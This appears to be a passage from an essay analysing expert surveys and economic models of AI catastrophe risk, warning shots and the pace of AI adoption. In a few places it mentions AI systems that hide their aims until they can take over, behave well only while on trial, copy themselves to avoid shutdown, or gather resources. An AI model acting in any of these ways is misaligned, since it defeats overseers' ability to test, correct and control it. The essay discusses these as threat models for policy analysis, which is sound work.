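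Respondents to the 2026 survey also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the general public 35 percent. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

This leaves a gap between 50 deaths and 800 million. These events would add almost nothing to the expected loss if most of them killed a few hundred people, but about 6 percentage points if they all killed just under a tenth of humanity. A smooth curve through the experts' 62 percent and their 5 percent for rapid progress by 2050 would make extinction about 70 percent as likely as losing a tenth of humanity, which seems far too high. The 62 percent also includes events that do $100 billion in damage and kill nobody, so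 it doesn't belong on a curve of deaths.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess whichever of 24 AI risks they knew about (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, which gives the distribution directly, without subtraction. With no extra safety measures, the most severe level received an average of 21.5 percent of the points for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safety measures, both averages fell to 12 percent.

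This format is better, but its levels are too broad for this purpose. The top one starts at a million deaths, or one in 8,000 people, and includes everything up to extinction. A 21.5 percent chance of reaching it therefore gives an expected loss of between 0.003 and 21.5 percent of the population. An event could also qualify with no deaths, through $100 billion in financial losses or a global slide into dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm within a level may not be equally bad. A modeller also can't add up the 24 probabilities, because the risks overlap and several could lead to the same disaster.

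### What the respondents may have meant

Some surveys combine death with other outcomes in a single question. Jones cites estimates of 5 and 10 percent that AI researchers gave to AI Impacts, which asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If half of the 5 percent were disempowerment, and disempowerment were half as bad as extinction, the expected loss would fall to 3.75 percent, below the 4.9 percent cutoff.

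The version of the question with the 10 percent median also specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI. That is a narrower event, so its probability shouldn't be higher than the broader version's. Different researchers answered each version, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the change in wording doubled the median.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used a similar category, extinction or severe disempowerment. After a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 attendees gave this outcome a median probability of 70 percent if AI development continued unimpeded. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate after the event. None of the self-described experts did, and 20 percent of them lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, so their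 answers are weak evidence of what other people think, and we can't tell from the question how many deaths they had in mind.

Medians create another problem, because the difference between two medians needn't be anyone's view. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| | More than 10% die | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 11% | 1% |
| Second | 5% | 3% | 2% |
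| Third | 30% | 1% | 29% |
| **Median** | **12%** | **3%** | **2%** |

The first two medians match the tournament experts' answers, and subtracting one from the other gives 9 percent. But the median probability that forecasters here give to a catastrophe with survivors is only 2 percent. A modeller can avoid this error by subtracting within each person's answers before taking the median, or by using means, since the difference between two means equals the mean of the differences.

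A planner who trusted every forecaster equally would use the mean forecast, which can be much higher than the median. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the skeptics' final median for existential catastrophe was 0.12 percent, but their mean was 0.46 percent. At least one of the 11 skeptics said 2 percent, and a single forecast that high accounts for about 40 percent of the mean. The planner's decision could therefore depend on whether one person had thought carefully.

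### Who gets rewarded for predicting extinction?

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, which gives them a reason to understate its probability. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 3 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe with survivors, for a combined risk of 12 percent. If they care only about their score in futures where people survive, they should report no chance of extinction and a 9.3 percent chance of catastrophe.

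Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to predicting extinction, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For forecasts beyond 2030, the 2022 tournament therefore rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Organizers can pay these rewards immediately, but the method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions rather than knowledge of AI.

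People who did well on this measure gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimates for 2100 were 1.82 percent for an AI catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction. The expected loss is then at least 0.26 percent, about three times the extinction figure, so an extinction-only model would leave out most of that loss. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew.

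Forecasters' records don't yet show whether superforecasters or experts are more believable. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated some AI progress. Experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The tournament's questions for 2030 should allow a better test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says those questions may show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk.

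Economists disagree less about the flaws of these forecasts than about whether anything better exists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters in an economic model and calls them the "gold standard" for that purpose. The blog post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that no combined forecast of existential risk looks reliable. The forecasts can be the best available and still be unreliable, so a modeller who uses them should at least check whether the decision holds under a different curve or a different group of forecasters.

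### Better questions

A more useful survey would place its thresholds where the expected loss is most uncertain. Each band adds uncertainty equal to its probability multiplied by its width. The tournament experts put 9 percent on a band from 10 to 100 percent of people killed, which leaves 8.1 percentage points of uncertainty. If their views followed the smooth curve, adding a threshold at half of humanity would reduce this to about 3.8 points, and adding another at a quarter would reduce it to 2.1. Thresholds at a thousand, a million and 100 million deaths would help regulators more than they would help Jones's planner.

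Each respondent should divide 100 percent among mutually exclusive outcomes, including no catastrophe, and organizers should publish the individual answers. Respondents should assume a stated level of AI progress and economic growth, so that the risks and benefits apply to the same scenario. They should also say when the catastrophe would happen and what would happen to the survivors.

The planner also needs to know what would happen without AI. In the 2026 survey, experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 under rapid AI progress at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI alone. Under slow progress, they attributed about 30 percent of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of around 7 percent. The risk from other causes is then about 5 percent in both cases, so these experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from other dangers. Asking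 them about this directly would be better than piecing together an estimate from medians.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the next thousand years, in a format closer to the right one. The outcomes were mutually exclusive and included extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human wellbeing. The median skeptic gave these outcomes a total probability of 30 percent and the median concerned participant gave them 40 percent, though the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 had differed by a factor of more than 160. The longer period explains part of the agreement, because the skeptics expected AI to become dangerous much later.

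## Would a smaller AI catastrophe come first and make the larger one less likely?

Surveys that ask about several death tolls treat them as separate outcomes, but a smaller disaster can come before a larger one. If an AI accident killed a million people, governments and companies could slow AI down, regulate it or stop it. People who work on AI safety call such an event a warning shot. The planner in Jones's model can't respond to one, because the planner decides only once and the whole risk falls at that moment.

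### What a warning is worth

Take a 5 percent risk of extinction. In half of the futures that would end that way, a smaller catastrophe comes first, and the response to it cuts the remaining risk by 40 percent. The risk of extinction is then

5% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 4%

The smaller catastrophe also kills people. If it has a 10 percent chance of happening and kills a share ψ of the population, it adds 10% × ψ to the expected loss, while the response to it reduces that loss by 1 percentage point. Compared with the same 5 percent risk and no warning, the smaller catastrophe therefore does more harm than good if it kills over 10 percent of people. This calculation counts its victims twice in futures where everyone dies later. Counting them once raises the threshold to about 12 percent. The threshold would also be higher if the population later recovered.

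With the same numbers, a smaller catastrophe should also change people's estimate of the extinction risk. Half of that risk falls in the 10 percent of futures that include a smaller catastrophe, so the risk in those futures is 25 percent, or 15 percent after the response, compared with about 2.8 percent in the others. Jones's planner with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth accepts a risk of at most 4.9 percent. This planner should therefore continue with AI if no smaller catastrophe occurs but give it up entirely after one, because even 15 percent is far above that limit.

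Giving up AI lowers this planner's welfare by 4.9 percent, but only in the 10 percent of futures with a warning, so the expected loss is about 0.5 percentage points. In return, the extinction risk falls by half. The table shows how much more extinction risk the planner accepts at the start when stopping is an option, if the chance of the smaller catastrophe stays at 10 percent.

| Share killed by the smaller catastrophe | Nobody responds | Response cuts remaining risk by 40% | Society gives up AI |
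|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 4.9% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research multiplies all later danger by 0.36. At that rate, a pause of about six months would be enough for a 40 percent cut, but nobody knows the true rate.

### Is it better to wait or to try AI and see?

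Society can also learn before any disaster happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the case for going slowly. In their model, AI either will or won't cause a disaster, and nobody knows which. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that AI is safe, whether or not they use it. If a disaster does strike, some industries can't return to the old technology and go on suffering damage. An industry should adopt AI only when its yearly gain is greater than

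(chance of a disaster that year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (future losses if it can't)

In their example, the chance that AI will ever cause a disaster starts at 20 percent. They set it at twice the median risk of extinction in a survey of AI experts to allow for less severe misuse. A disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using AI can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8 percent.

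Faster growth delays full adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. But under the model's adoption condition, the first industries should switch sooner, after about 9 years with the faster technology compared with 18 with the slower one.

The result holds only if the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the output AI produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example, so it doesn't cover the 10 percent growth in Jones's model.

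Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people often discover harms only by using a technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples. Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period, and with probability μ it also does damage d. Using AI fully in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then stop, trying it is worth

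b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where β is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of continuing with AI that has turned out to be safe.

With b = 1, d = 10 and β = 0.9, a planner who couldn't learn would accept up to a 10 percent chance that AI is harmful. The option to stop raises this limit to 17 percent. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft gives 21 percent because of a sign error.) If nobody can undo adoption, Gans's payoffs imply full adoption only when the chance of harm is below about 5.5 percent. Between that and about 12 percent, the planner starts with partial use, and above 12 percent the planner refuses AI altogether.

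Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether people can learn about AI's risks without using it. Gans's argument seems right for misinformation, but it can't justify risking extinction to find out whether the risk is real, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to use what was learned.

Testing before release is a compromise. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that a regulator either allow a system's immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. They find that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the best outcome, because developers may disagree with the regulator about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. In another version of the paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) find that mandatory testing combined with liability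 for harm can achieve it when tests are cheap. But a trial helps only if the dangerous behavior shows up on a small scale, and an AI that could recognize a trial might behave well until it was over.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. The paper assumes that society can't reverse an expansion and that the company in charge cares too little about harm to others. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns, by capping how quickly the company can scale up the technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

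### A disaster that has already begun

All of these plans are harder to carry out if harm takes time to appear. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models an activity in which each new level may trigger a catastrophe after a random delay, so one may already be on its way because of something people did years ago. The best policy depends on these past steps and can involve stopping for a while and then starting again.

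To see why speed matters, suppose each new level of AI capability has a 5 percent chance of setting off a catastrophe, which then takes five years on average to arrive. If a society climbs five levels almost at once, there is a 23 percent chance that a catastrophe is already under way. If it waits five years between levels and no catastrophe arrives, the chance is about 8 percent when it reaches the fifth level. In a 2019 version of the paper, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, Liski and Salanié found that rapid past growth calls for more caution and less total experimentation.

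A period without a disaster is also less reassuring when disasters take longer to arrive. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, where they take twenty years, five years without one lower the estimated chance that one is coming from 20 percent to about 16 percent. Someone who wrongly thought they took five years would lower it to 8 percent. And a decade without a disaster from weak AI is little evidence of what a much stronger system will do.

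If a catastrophe is already under way when the warning comes, giving up AI may not prevent it. The 8.8 percent in the first table assumes that stopping removes all the remaining risk. If stopping removed only half of it, the planner would accept 5.9 percent.

### Would people recognize the warning?

The worst failures may come without warning, for example if an AI hides its aims until it can win. According to *preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, early arguments about AI safety often assumed this, but the assumption is weaker now because AI abilities are uneven and progress may be gradual. An AI that is good at some parts of a takeover and bad at others might try too early and fail.

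People could still explain a failure away. A comment on the forum post *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern on Sydney, Bing's chatbot, which misbehaved in 2023. Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since people can disagree about whether the same incident is a sign of disaster or a minor bug that the company can easily fix. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also notes that people interpret the same evidence about AI risk differently. Its list of possible warnings includes a small disaster, a failed attempt by an AI to do something harmful, and an AI that slowly gathers resources.

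Even people who accept a warning might not change course. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study of disagreements about AI risk, the skeptics said their estimate of existential risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Jones's planner would still adopt AI at that level of risk with γ = 2 or 3.

Competition could also stop people from acting on what they learn. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy a powerful AI first. If it goes wrong, both suffer the same loss, D, whoever deployed it. Each assumes that the other will deploy if it doesn't, so waiting offers no protection, and D drops out of the decision. What remains is the cost of deployment, I, and the probability that the AI is safe, π. In a winner-takes-all race, the rivals deploy once the prize is worth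 I/π, while a planner who counts both rivals' losses would wait until it was worth

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

With I = 1, π = 80 percent and D = 10, the rivals deploy at 1.25 and the planner at 6.25. If a smaller disaster convinces everyone that D is 20, the planner waits until 11.25, but the rivals still deploy at 1.25. Tan concludes that a warning shot alone won't slow the race. It may even speed the race up if each side thinks its own AI is safer than the other's.

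I think this conclusion is too strong even for Tan's own model, because a disaster would probably also teach people that AI is less likely to be safe. If it lowered π from 80 to 50 percent, the rivals would wait until the prize was worth 2, which is some improvement but still far short of what the planner would want. The result also holds only if neither side believes the other might hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other slowing down have a reason to slow down themselves.

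A disaster could still help by making new rules politically possible. Tan suggests that developers put up a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. Another option is to share the prize. In the example with D = 10, the loser would have to receive 40 percent of it for the rivals to wait as long as the planner would.

A smaller catastrophe could also make extinction more likely. If it killed many officials or bankrupted governments, fewer people would be able to regulate AI, and frightened countries might hand more of their defense to AI. If the remaining extinction risk were equally likely to rise or fall by 40 percent after the smaller catastrophe, the overall risk would stay at 5 percent.

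People can also overreact. *Dark Speculation* (2025) examines the case where a regulator greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. For Jones's planner, needlessly giving up AI forever is as bad as a 4.9 percent chance of extinction if γ = 2, or a 35 percent chance if γ = 1.01.

### How people have responded to past disasters

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used Covid-19 as a test. In 2021, he advised people worried about AI to practise by trying to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. One goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He argued that this should have been much easier than restricting AI, because few people profit from the research and a pandemic had just killed tens of millions. In Soares (2022), *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much*, he reported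 that these efforts had achieved "approximately nothing".

That was only two years after the pandemic began. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* says scientists had kept the argument among themselves for years until Covid brought it into politics, and that President Trump was preparing a crackdown. So the pandemic did eventually contribute to a response. But much of the public argument was about whether this virus came from a laboratory, a separate question from whether the research is too dangerous.

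Commenters also objected that Covid is a single case. They pointed to the response to the September 11 attacks, the work to fix computers before the year 2000, and the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. One commenter on LessWrong recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That helps explain the bans on chemical weapons and on the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but it suggests that AI would be harder to ban, because many people want it very much.

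Some of the replies included rough probabilities. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 percent. If one happened, he gave an 80 percent chance that society would put more into safety, and then a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. Eli Lifland thought a warning shot much more likely, at 75 percent. But he gave only a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan, a 35 percent chance that they could get it carried out, and a 5 percent chance that it would then prevent disaster.

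| Estimate | Share of extinction risk removed | A 5% risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage example above | 20% | 4.0% |
| Larsen | At most 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Lifland | 0.66% | 4.97% |

Both sets of numbers are quick guesses, but they suggest that the 20 percent reduction in the example is optimistic. Larsen and others were more hopeful about AI companies than about governments. Researchers who saw a system fail might move to safety work without waiting for a new law.

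A shock can lead a country to give up a technology or to compete harder. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up its plan to give up nuclear power, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the United States spent more on science. According to *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, the US National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, although Americans had already known about Soviet scientific progress. A demonstration of dangerous AI in a rival country could easily push a country to compete harder too.

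A disaster may not be necessary, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that no event will serve as a fire alarm for advanced AI by making it socially acceptable to act afraid. He cites a 1968 experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke reported it 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who stayed calm.

Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to react but doubts that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even while a fire alarm rang. Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish. For example, a small group of scientists worried about the ozone layer first, and then a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led several countries to restrict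 the gases responsible. Concern about combining DNA from different organisms also spread from a few researchers before biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks.

The 2026 calls to slow AI development look more like these cases than like a response to a disaster. In August, the AI Futures Project set out options that included a temporary pause and a cap on each company's monthly risk. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down could allow another year or two for safety research and testing. As Gan describes them, both proposals are about preparing for more capable systems. The August proposal came before that autumn's AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they can't have prompted it. The attacks may have strengthened later calls, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

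Grace also points out that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what to do when one rings. Governments could do the same for AI by agreeing now which events would trigger a pause, who would decide whether such an event had happened, and what evidence would be enough to end the pause. They would then have less to argue about after an accident, when companies would have a strong incentive to call it a minor bug.
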